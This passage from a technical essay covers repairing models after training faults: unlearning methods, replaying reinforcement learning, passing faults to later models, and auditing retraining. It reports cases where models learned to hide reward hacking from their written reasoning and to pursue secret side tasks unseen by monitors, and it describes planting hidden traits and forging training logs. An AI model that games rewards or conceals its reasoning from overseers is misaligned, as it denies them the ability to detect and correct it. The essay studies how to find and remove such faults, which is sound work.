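$$P[\text{recovered} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The definition comes from privacy research, but it also covers backdoors, because S can be the set of models that respond to a trigger. Suppose that one in a million retrained models would do so by chance. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the chance for the recovered model is at most 2.7 + 10, or about 13 in a million. This applies only to the data that the team removed.

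The amount of noise is the main difficulty. When the removed data is a small part of the dataset, Mu and Klabjan's formula makes the noise proportional to

$$(1 + \eta L)^T - (1 + \eta L)^K$$

where L is the largest curvature the loss can have. For a run of 1,000 steps with ηL = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps rewound | Noise, compared with no rewinding |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 900 | 63% |
| 990 | 9% |
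| 1,000 | None |

Repeating half the run hardly reduces the noise, because the formula has to allow for the worst case, in which every step widens the gap between the runs by 1%. In practice the gap may shrink, as it does in the one-weight example, but the proof can't rely on that.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent over the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches with Adam. Mu and Klabjan also used batches in their experiments. In one, they trained an image classifier on photos of 100 celebrities and then removed a few of the people. After they rewound 74% of the run, the classifier scored 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.984 for full retraining. They chose a fixed level of noise here instead of calculating it from the formula, so the score doesn't measure how well a model with the full guarantee would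 perform.

Mu and Klabjan can rewind without a saved checkpoint by solving each training step backwards. In the one-weight model, a step that moved halfway to a target a and ended at w must have started at 2w − a. The final weight of 9.5 and the target of 8 give 11 as the weight before the last step. Then 11 and the target of 20 give 2, the weight before the bad update. But each backward step doubles any error, so a rounding error of 0.001 would grow to more than 1,000 after 20 steps.

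Abdullah X avoids this for recent steps by saving the changes themselves. The system can record which bits changed in each number and flip them back, which restores the earlier state exactly. Ordinary subtraction can miss that state because of rounding. In the earlier three-digit example, 1,000 + 4 rounded to 1,000, so subtracting 4 would give 996. The team then has to rerun the good updates that came after the restored state.

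Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start from the finished model and need no checkpoint. They object that the noise in Rewind-to-Delete grows exponentially with the curvature limit L, which is hard to determine for a modern network. Their method works as follows:

1. Shrink the model, if necessary, so that the overall length of its list of weights is at most C₀.
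2. Train on the retained data for a limited number of steps. At each step, cut the gradient to a length of at most C₁ and add random noise to every weight.
3. Continue with ordinary training, without noise, until the model is accurate again.

The limits on length replace any assumption about the shape of the loss. However the original training went, the shrunken model can be only so far from the one that clean data would have given, and enough noise hides a difference of that size. In the basic version with T noisy steps and learning rate γ, the noise needs a variance of

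$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\, T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1 \gamma T\big)^2$$

The noise sharply lowers the model's accuracy at first. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch (a full pass over the data) of ordinary training. For an image classifier with 20,000 weights, the method needed 20% to 50% fewer epochs than retraining to reach the same accuracy, but the highest accuracy in that comparison was only 50%. With a larger pretrained network, where only the last few layers had learned from the removed data, the saving was 10% on one dataset and 6% on another.

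The method suits small models best. Each weight gets its own noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. In the run with 30 noisy steps, the noise from one step had a length of about 35, while the starting model's weight vector was limited to a length of 20. At the same noise level per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would get noise of length about 22,000. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on model size as a limitation.

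### Moving fine-tuning onto a restored base

If the fault was in pretraining, the team may restore the base model and then have to repeat the fine-tuning. It could instead treat the whole fine-tuning stage as one recorded difference, by subtracting the old base model's weights from the old fine-tuned model's and adding the result to the restored base.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested such transfers between versions of the same model. They added the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 to the base model of Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion weights. On an instruction-following test, the score rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1. On competition mathematics problems, it rose from 19.3% to 29.9%, far below the 50.3% of Meta's model.

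Transfer can also make a model much worse. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the same mathematics data. They added the weight changes from fine-tuning the four earlier checkpoints to the last one. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems without fine-tuning and 75.5% when fine-tuned directly.

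| Checkpoint that supplied the difference | Score after adding it | Score after adding it and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, step 300,000 | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| First stage, step 600,000 | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| First stage, step 929,000 (end) | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Second stage, step 6,000 | 77.1% | 77.2% |

The difference from the nearest checkpoint worked better than direct fine-tuning, while the differences from the two oldest checkpoints ruined the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when no loss barrier separates the two base models. The old difference is therefore more likely to work after a late fault than after an early one. The team can check for a barrier by averaging the weights of the two base models. If the average has a much higher loss than either model, the transfer will probably fail.

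Even an unsuccessful transfer can be a good starting point for further fine-tuning. This brought all four models above the score for direct fine-tuning, and in Lin and colleagues' tests it usually took fewer steps. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes another way to carry fine-tuning over to a new version without retraining or extra data, and recommends continuing to check for errors and biases afterwards.

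After a poisoning, the old difference is suspect because it consists entirely of affected updates. Lin and colleagues did not test poisoned models, and it is unknown how much of a backdoor such a difference can carry. If the team has the resources, repeating the fine-tuning on the restored base is safer.

### Choosing a method

For a single developer with a large language model, separate adapters are the most practical of these preparations, though they protect only the fine-tuning. None of the methods has been shown to remove pretraining data from such a model with little computation.

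| Method | Computation after a fault | Storage | Guarantee | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a correction forward | More than replaying the later updates | The weights at every later update | None for large networks | Save the weights or a full run log |
| FedRecover | About 11% of the clients' work, plus the server's estimates | Every client's gradients and the weights from every round | Limited distance from retraining if the loss is strongly convex | Record every round |
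| Crab | Brief client training for each stored round after the restart point | About 42% of the client records | Limited distance from retraining that starts at the same point | Record selected rounds and clients |
| SISA | Retraining of the affected shards | A checkpoint per slice in every shard | No remaining model has seen the data | Split the data and train separate models |
| S³T | None until no copy is usable | Several sets of adapters | No active adapter has seen the data | Fine-tune several copies |
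| Deleting an adapter | Seconds, plus any retraining | One adapter per source | The frozen base is unchanged | Keep the base frozen and the adapters separate |
| Rewind-to-Delete | K of the T original steps | One checkpoint | Statistical, for smooth losses and plain gradient descent | Add noise to the original model |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 6% to 50% fewer epochs than retraining in tests | The finished model | Statistical, for any loss | None |
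| Moving a fine-tuning difference | One addition, plus any further fine-tuning | The old base and the fine-tuned model | None | Save both models |

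## Replaying training on data the model produced

The replays described so far reuse batches of text from outside the model, such as forum posts, which stay the same whatever happens to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so removing an early update changes the data that every later update should have used.

### How the model shapes its own training data

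Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and writes several rollouts.
2. A grader scores each rollout. The grader may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, or another model.
3. The optimizer changes the weights to make rollouts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. The changed model writes the rollouts for the next round.

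If update 50 was bad, the model wrote every later rollout with weights that the clean run will never have. In the bank example, the instruction "transfer half of A" was still valid after the repair, but the recorded amount was not. The task is like the instruction and the rollout is like the amount, so the team can keep the tasks but can't assume the rollouts are still valid.

A few rollouts used after update 50 may still be clean, because large systems generate rollouts and train on them at the same time. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of AI agents that supervises reinforcement learning. In its longest run, a rollout could be up to three model versions old. With that limit, updates 51 to 53 could still use some rollouts from before the fault. The run log should therefore record which model version generated each rollout. It should also record the probability the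 model gave each token, because some of the methods below need it.

### Old rollouts, new scores or new rollouts

After restoring a clean checkpoint, a team can train on the old rollouts as recorded, rescore them with a corrected grader before training, or have the restored model generate new ones.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is B, but the answer key lists C. At the restored checkpoint, the model answers C 20% of the time. The original run then rewarded C because of the error in the key, and by update 60 the model answered C 90% of the time. The log for update 60 contains ten rollouts, nine with C and one with B. In the replay, the team has left out the updates between the checkpoint and update 60, so the model still answers C only 20% of the time.

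If a single weight controls the probability p of answering C, a simple form of the update pushes that weight by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, g_i$$

Here n is the number of rollouts, r is a rollout's score and r̄ is the average score. The factor g measures how much raising the weight favours that answer. With p = 0.2, g is 1 − p = 0.8 for C and −p = −0.2 for B. For the old rollouts and old scores, r̄ is 0.9, so the push is (9 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.09.

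| Option | Rollouts | Score for C | Score for B | Push towards C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rollouts, old scores | 9 C, 1 B | 1 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Old rollouts, corrected scores | 9 C, 1 B | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
| New rollouts, corrected scores | 2 C, 8 B on average | 0 | 1 | −0.16 |

Using the old scores repeats the fault. Correcting them reverses the direction of the update, but the update is only a little over half as strong as it should be because the batch still has the faulty model's mix of answers. There is also a 35% chance that ten rollouts from the faulty model contain no B, in which case all ten would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

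The usual adjustment for a different mix is to weight each rollout by the clean model's probability of writing it, divided by the old model's. This ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for C and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for B. The weighted batch counts as two C's and eight B's, which gives the correct push of −0.16. But a single rollout has 80% of the weight, so if its reasoning contains a strange step, the model learns that step with eight times the normal weight. The method becomes impractical for long rollouts because the ratios for all the tokens multiply. If the clean model gives each token a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004.

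Training programs usually limit these ratios, and the limit can make things worse. Tang and colleagues, for example, started with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 when they trained two small Qwen3 language models on mathematics. In the common form of the method, a rollout stops having any effect once the model has moved beyond the range in the direction the score pushes it. If a replay uses the logged probabilities, rollouts with corrected scores therefore have no effect, because the clean model already gives B a far higher probability than the old one did. The old, wrong scores push the other way, so the limit does not apply to them, and they move the model towards C by the full 0.16. A team can avoid this by calculating the ratios as if the restored model had produced the old rollouts, which gives the weaker push of −0.09 in the table.

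Rescoring also requires a grader that is better than the old one. Tang and colleagues' agents test proposed grading rules on stored rollouts, including some that the old rule misjudged and some that it judged correctly. In one case, a new rule was supposed to remove the penalty for answers cut off by the length limit. One agent read the code and found that the rule could also remove the penalty for repetition. Tang and colleagues later confirmed this with four made-up answers. The two repetitive ones should have scored 0.3, but the first draft of the rule gave them 1.0.

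Generating new rollouts is the cleanest option but takes the most computation. In Tang and colleagues' coding run, 128 GPUs generated training rollouts while 64 updated the weights, so replaying stored rollouts could require only a third of the GPUs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. At that rate, redoing the final week after a fault would mean generating about 25 million rollouts again.

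If the team generates new rollouts, the replay also becomes a new run. Sampling is random, and tools such as web search may return different results, so the team can't expect to match any earlier run. Reusing the old rollouts can allow an exact replay, but only of a declared run that trains on those same rollouts, and that run may learn the same fault from them.

If a fault changed the model's behaviour, the team should reuse only the rollouts the model wrote before the fault and generate new ones to replace the rest. The later rollouts are still useful for testing the new grader and finding out when the behaviour began. If the fault was small and recent, the model that wrote them may still be similar enough to the clean model for corrected scores to work.

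### Graders that saw the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating, so they try to keep it from affecting the reward. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of learning not to take them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that they had accidentally let reasoning affect the reward.

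Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a technical error that let the reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to three kinds of task: using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its account of the error, Anthropic does not explain how it found the error or mention any retraining to remove the effects.

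Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The company's tests gave mixed evidence. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not lower its mathematics scores, which suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. Neither test can separate the error's effect from that of other changes made since the previous model.

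Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company's procedures more than the damage. Redwood, an AI safety organization, points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples near the end of training. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. It suggests two checks:

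- Read 100 random samples of exactly what the grader receives. If each affected sample shows the exposure, the chance of missing an 8% fault this way is about 0.02%. The chance of missing the earlier fault would have been at least 99%.
- Change only the reasoning in a sample of rollouts, and see whether the scores change. A program can do this for many rollouts at once.

Redwood guesses that one person would have needed a few hours to find the larger fault and a couple of weeks to build a reasonably reliable process. It also notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely heavily on reading the model's reasoning.

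In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect it automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of its own graders had read the models' reasoning too. OpenAI reported that this affected under 3.8% of samples in the most affected models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives a figure of 1.5% of rollouts.

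To investigate the consequences, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They disagreed no more than two graders with slightly different instructions did. A general score for how well a monitor can understand the model from its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had.

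Redwood concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its main objection is that the tests could miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or about one in 67,000 of all rollouts, and the grader lowered the score only for those. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The size of the training run would help outsiders judge, but it is a commercial secret.

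The retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest of these tests to a selective replay, because OpenAI repeated the training without the fault and compared the results. But OpenAI compared a broad average, which could miss a change in rare statements. To detect such a change, a team would have to search the rollouts of both runs for those statements.

Google measured the effect in a smaller case, a training run that was not part of any released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from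 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A team that counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

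Correcting the scores is of little use after this kind of fault. A new grader can score only the answers, but it can't restore sentences the model had already learned to leave out of its reasoning, so a model trained on those rollouts would still learn to reason without mentioning its shortcuts. The team needs new rollouts from a checkpoint saved before the first exposed episode. When 8% of episodes are affected throughout a run, that is probably the checkpoint from the start of reinforcement learning.

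### Faults that pass to later models

Restoring one model may not be enough, because developers also train new models on the output of old ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts by earlier Claude models. According to Anthropic, those models had learned from even earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs. Fixing the grader for the next run does not remove a habit that the new model copied before that run began.

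Filtering the old model's output for visible problems may not remove the habit either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another test, the model that wrote the numbers had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code. Models trained only on its filtered numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions.

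The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. To see why a shared base matters, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's a rises to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student from the same base is then trained to match that output. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each rises to 0.05, and the student gains half of the teacher's preference for owls without training on any text about owls. In a different base model, the numbers might depend on b and a third weight, so the student could learn the same numbers without changing a.

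Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. The proof covers only a single step, and real training takes many.

Later tests produced different results on how robust the effect is. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues designed a related attack that worked between different models and survived a complete paraphrase of the dataset. Using a different base model or paraphrasing the data therefore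 lowers the risk of accidental transfer, but neither reliably stops someone from planting a trait deliberately.

The safest rule for a recovery team is to trace data by the model that produced it as well as by its content. Each item's provenance should identify the exact checkpoint that wrote, labelled or selected it. The team can then scan the lineage as a database scans its log, marking everything that used a faulty model's output.

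| What the later model received | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Text or reasoning written by the faulty model | Generate it again with a clean model, then repeat the training on it |
| Scores or labels from the faulty model | Score the data again, and replace rollouts written after the first affected update |
| Documents selected by the faulty model | Run the selection again, including on documents it rejected |
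| Training signals from a faulty expert during a merger | Repair the expert, then merge again |

The last row applies to models such as Beam, for which Reflection AI trained separate experts and combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model generates rollouts and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The student's rollouts may contain nothing suspicious, so the team also has to record which teacher scored them.

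Retraining all descendants could take more computation than repairing the original model. A team may accept some of them after testing, particularly those trained on only a few labels from the faulty model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This could help a team tell whether a later run created an unwanted trait or strengthened one the model had inherited.

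### Training runs steered by AI agents

When agents run the training, a faulty model can also influence decisions about settings, graders and data. In Tang and colleagues' system, some agents watch the run, others propose changes, and an Orchestrator approves and applies the changes. Some take effect while training continues, and for others the Orchestrator stops the run and resumes it from a checkpoint.

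Every resumed run records its parent run and the checkpoint it started from. If it starts from checkpoint 100, its active history includes the parent's observations up to step 100, followed by its own. The parent's later observations stay available as research history, but the agents can tell that those observations do not describe the current weights. This arrangement is the same as PostgreSQL's timelines, except that it also records the reasons for each change and the evidence behind it.

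The settings do not automatically return to their earlier values. Tang and colleagues write the state after a restart as

$$(\theta_b,\ z_b,\ c_k \oplus \delta_k)$$

The weights θ and the optimizer and data state z come from checkpoint b, but the settings c come from just before the stop, combined with the new change δ. This makes sense after a crash, when the team wants to keep its improvements. After a fault in the grading or data, reusing those settings can carry the fault's consequences back to a clean checkpoint.

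In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, for example, after a long period without progress, the agents raised from 0 to 0.003 a setting that encourages varied answers, between steps 108 and 129. Suppose a bad grader had caused the lack of progress, and the team went back to checkpoint 100. The weights would be from step 100, but the setting could still be 0.003, which was chosen to solve a problem the corrected run may not have. The Orchestrator decides which of these settings to keep before each stop, so they could be reviewed then.

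A decision needs review if its evidence came from the faulty part of the run, but it may still be right:

| Decision | Evidence | After the restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong answer in the key | The problem itself | Keep |
| Raise the setting for varied answers | Lack of progress in the faulty run | Return to the old value and test again |
| Drop tasks that the model always solves | The faulty model's success rates | Calculate the rates again |

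The third kind can change a large part of the data. In the 14.7-day coding run, the agents' pool of training tasks shrank from more than 700 to 656 and then to 453. The agents then restored 58 tasks and removed 55 others, leaving 456. A team that repeated the second round of such a run would also have to repeat the later selections.

Withdrawing a setting without going back to a checkpoint does not undo the training done under it. On one of the mathematics runs, Tang and colleagues' agents withdrew four of their 20 changes this way and repeated no steps. A general-purpose agent that went back to earlier checkpoints instead used 122 of its 273 steps to repeat earlier ones. For ordinary tuning, keeping the weights is clearly more efficient. But if one of the withdrawn changes had been a grader that rewarded cheating, the updates it influenced would still be in the model.

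Those updates may still affect the model even if its scores improve after a correction. In another run, the agents fixed four sets of grading errors between steps 3 and 38 without restarting. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2% by step 64, while a run with the original settings fell to 56.1%. The agents had also limited how far the model could drift from its starting point, so the grading fixes explain only part of the difference. The weights still included the updates made under the faulty grader, and an accuracy score would not reveal a habit learned from them.

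The agents' memory also needs attention, because an agent can keep acting on faulty results it has already read, as Yi and colleagues' agent did. Deleting the memory of the abandoned run would avoid that, but the agents might then try the same faulty change again. It is more useful to keep the record, mark each conclusion with the run and steps it came from, and block the agents from using conclusions from the faulty part until someone has checked them.

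## Checking the restored model and dealing with released copies

After a replay, the team must decide whether to release the resulting weights. It has to answer three separate questions, and strong evidence on one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Question | Useful evidence | Evidence that does not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team follow the declared procedure? | The run log, hashes of the complete state, an outside rerun or proof | Benchmark scores |
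| Is the unwanted influence gone? | A thorough search for the bad data, a checkpoint from before it, tests for the original fault | Matching hashes |
| Is the model fit for use? | Regression tests and held-out tests | A proof that training followed the log |

A team that removes a supplier's entire medical collection may get rid of the poison but end up with a model that gives bad medical answers.

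### Why weights cannot prove that data was absent

Comparing the finished weights with those of a clean run might seem to settle the second question. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that it can't, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In ordinary gradient descent, a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. Suppose the one-weight model now trains on two examples at a time and moves halfway to their average target. Starting from 2, a batch with targets of 4 and 20 moves the weight to 7. A batch with targets of 10 and 14 also moves it to 7.
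2. An owner who wants to hide the 20 can put the second batch in the log and leave every checkpoint unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.
3. An auditor who loads the earlier checkpoint and trains on the substitute batch arrives at the next checkpoint, so the false log passes.
4. If the owner replaces every batch that contained the hidden example, the same final weights have two valid histories, one with the example and one without it. A rule that accepts any weights a clean run could have produced would therefore accept a model that nobody has changed.

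In a real network, the substitute batch has to match the gradient for every weight. Large batches make this easier, because their averages vary less. If μ is the average update over all possible data, σ² is the total variance of the update from one example and b is the batch size, then

$$P\big(\text{distance from } \mu \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Two batches that are both within ε of μ are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible at any tolerance above zero, provided the owner can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data.

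They also tried it on a small handwritten-digit classifier. They drew random batches that excluded the hidden image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones.

Whether an auditor would accept that gap depends on how much rounding error they allow. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this error by rerunning logged steps of four small models. The error was about 10⁻⁸ for a similar digit classifier on a single GPU, so the forged step's gap would have been 100 times larger than the rounding error.

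Forging was hardest when every example in a batch needed replacing. The errors were at least 10,000 times the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times the rounding error in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. But when Suliman and colleagues replaced only one example in 100 and used bfloat16, the forged step's error was sometimes no larger than a genuine step's. This matters because a deletion request may involve only one example in a batch.

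Setting the tolerance is also difficult. An auditor who bases it on errors of 10⁻⁸ measured on one type of GPU might reject a genuine log from another type, where errors can reach 10⁻⁶. Suliman and colleagues found no error when they used deterministic settings on the original type of GPU, so an auditor who can do the same can require an exact match. They cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods cannot produce one.

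Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are rare. Under their assumptions, the volume of possible examples whose gradient is within ε of the target shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

or faster. Here d is the number of values in an example, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes its gradient. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the limit by a factor of 100,000. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need unusual examples, which statistical tests could detect. This is less reassuring for text, because a corpus can contain exact copies of a document. An owner could list a copy under another identifier without causing any error.

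Selective replay can remove most of the freedom to choose batches that forging requires. If the team sent links from a hash-chained log to an outside party during the original run, the batches were on record before anyone knew what would have to be removed. The auditor can then require the replay to use those same batches, with dummies in the removed slots. A substitute batch would fail this check even if its gradient matched exactly. The check still depends on the original log being accurate.

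### Proofs of training and unlearning

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, replace trust in the log with cryptographic proofs. These let a company show that it ran an agreed program correctly without revealing the data or the model. Their system works like this:

1. The company publishes hashes of the model, its training state, the training set and a list of removed records.
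2. When it adds data, it proves that it ran the agreed training program and that none of the new records is on the removed list.
3. When it removes data, it proves that it ran the agreed removal program and moved the records from the training set to the list.
4. Anyone who asked for a deletion receives a proof that their record is on the list.

The list of removed records can only grow, and each new proof confirms that none of them are in the training set. Without this rule, a company could prove it had deleted a record and then add it back. But the rule uses hashes of exact records, so a company could still add back a slightly edited copy.

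These proofs take a long time to produce. For a linear model trained on 100 examples with ten values each, the proof of training took 4 minutes 32 seconds. For a neural network with only four hidden units, it took more than 24 minutes.

The proof also covers only the program that both sides agreed on. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system with amnesiac unlearning, the method that subtracts recorded differences. Proving that removal took 2 minutes 18 seconds, less than half the time for retraining. The two proofs are equally valid, but subtraction can leave a model as far from the clean result as before. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a related proof system, adds defences against two known ways of forging batches: random search, and replacing an example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

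*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that all such methods depend on arrangements made in advance, a compatible training algorithm, or records that the provider keeps and discloses.

### Training Witnesses

Checking a random sample of updates is much faster than proving all of them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a sealed recording program that runs beside the training program:

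1. Before an update, the recorder stores a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state.
2. After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new state.
3. Only then does it decide at random whether to check the update. The trainer therefore cannot know in advance which updates are safe to falsify.
4. If it checks the update, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared program on the declared batch and compares the results.
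5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the previous one in a hash chain.

The fingerprint of the weights is a sketch, a small set of weighted sums. Suppose a row has two weights, a and b, and the sketch is 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, so a cheat can avoid detection only by changing both in a particular ratio, such as raising a by 4 and lowering b by 3. With l sums per row, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. An ordinary hash would catch every change, including harmless rounding differences between machines.

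The recorder also stores hashes of short, overlapping stretches of the training text. An auditor can use these to search for a removed passage inside a longer document, though an edited passage would have different hashes.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, and checked 1% of the updates. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

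If the recorder checks each update independently with probability p, and a check always exposes a bad update, the chance of catching at least one of k bad updates is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Bad updates | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 95.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

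At a checking rate of 1%, it takes 299 bad updates to reach a 95% chance of detection. A trainer who secretly spread 2,500 poisoned documents over 2,500 updates would almost certainly be caught, but one who packed them into ten updates would escape detection about nine times in ten.

The guaranteed chance of detection is much lower than the table suggests, because a carefully designed change can leave the sketch unchanged. The recorder's only other test of the weights compares a single weight chosen at random. If the change altered 1,000 of 2 billion weights, each check would have a 1 in 2 million chance of finding it. Such changes may be hard to exploit in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-weight model without changing its sketch, but the sketch still detected every meaningful change in the output.

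The system also depends on several assumptions about trust:

- **The recorder stays sealed.** It runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it undetected. They describe part of its protection against interference from other Python code as best-effort.
- **Each run gets one attempt.** A trainer who could restart in secret until no check hit a bad update would eventually pass.
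- **The starting model is known.** The verifier needs the initial weights and optimizer state, but the method does not establish whether they are clean. A poisoned base model would pass.

Training Witnesses is practical for showing outsiders that a large replay followed its declared data. It offers weaker protection than a complete cryptographic proof when the owner has full control of the hardware.

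### How matching hashes can hide a bug

A team that trusts its own staff may need neither system, since it can run the reference and the replay separately and compare their hashes. But when the two runs share code, as in Abdullah X's experiments, a bug in that code can give both the same wrong result.

In the earlier one-weight example, the correct replay leaves out the bad target of 20 and goes from 2 to 5. Suppose the program replaces the bad example with a dummy whose target is 0, but a bug makes it ignore the dummy's zero weight. The model then moves from 2 to 1 on the dummy and to 4.5 on the last good example. The reference run has the same bug and also ends at 4.5, so the hashes match.

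Replaying with nothing removed would miss this bug, because that replay contains no dummies. Two small tests would find it:

- Change the dummy's text and run the update again. The result should stay exactly the same.
- Run a tiny model whose correct answer someone has calculated by hand or with separately written code.

The team should also confirm that removing an example with a nonzero gradient changes the weights. If it doesn't, the program may be ignoring the removal list.

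### A behavioural test with missing controls

Abdullah X's experiment with Llama 3.2 1B shows that a behavioural test can reveal little without suitable comparisons. After the exact replay without 400 of the TOFU questions, Abdullah X gave the original and replayed models a standard test on those questions. The test calculates a truth ratio for each question, which compares the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers.

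The two sets of scores were almost the same. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, was 0.015, so the number of scores below any given value differed by at most six out of 400 questions. The KS distance from a separately trained model that had never seen the questions was 0.2075 for the original and 0.2100 for the replay, or 83 and 84 questions.

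Abdullah X does not conclude that exact replay failed to make the model forget, because two controls were missing. The separately trained model came from a different training run, so its scores could differ for other reasons. Nobody had tested the base model before fine-tuning, so there was no record of how much the original model had learned from the questions.

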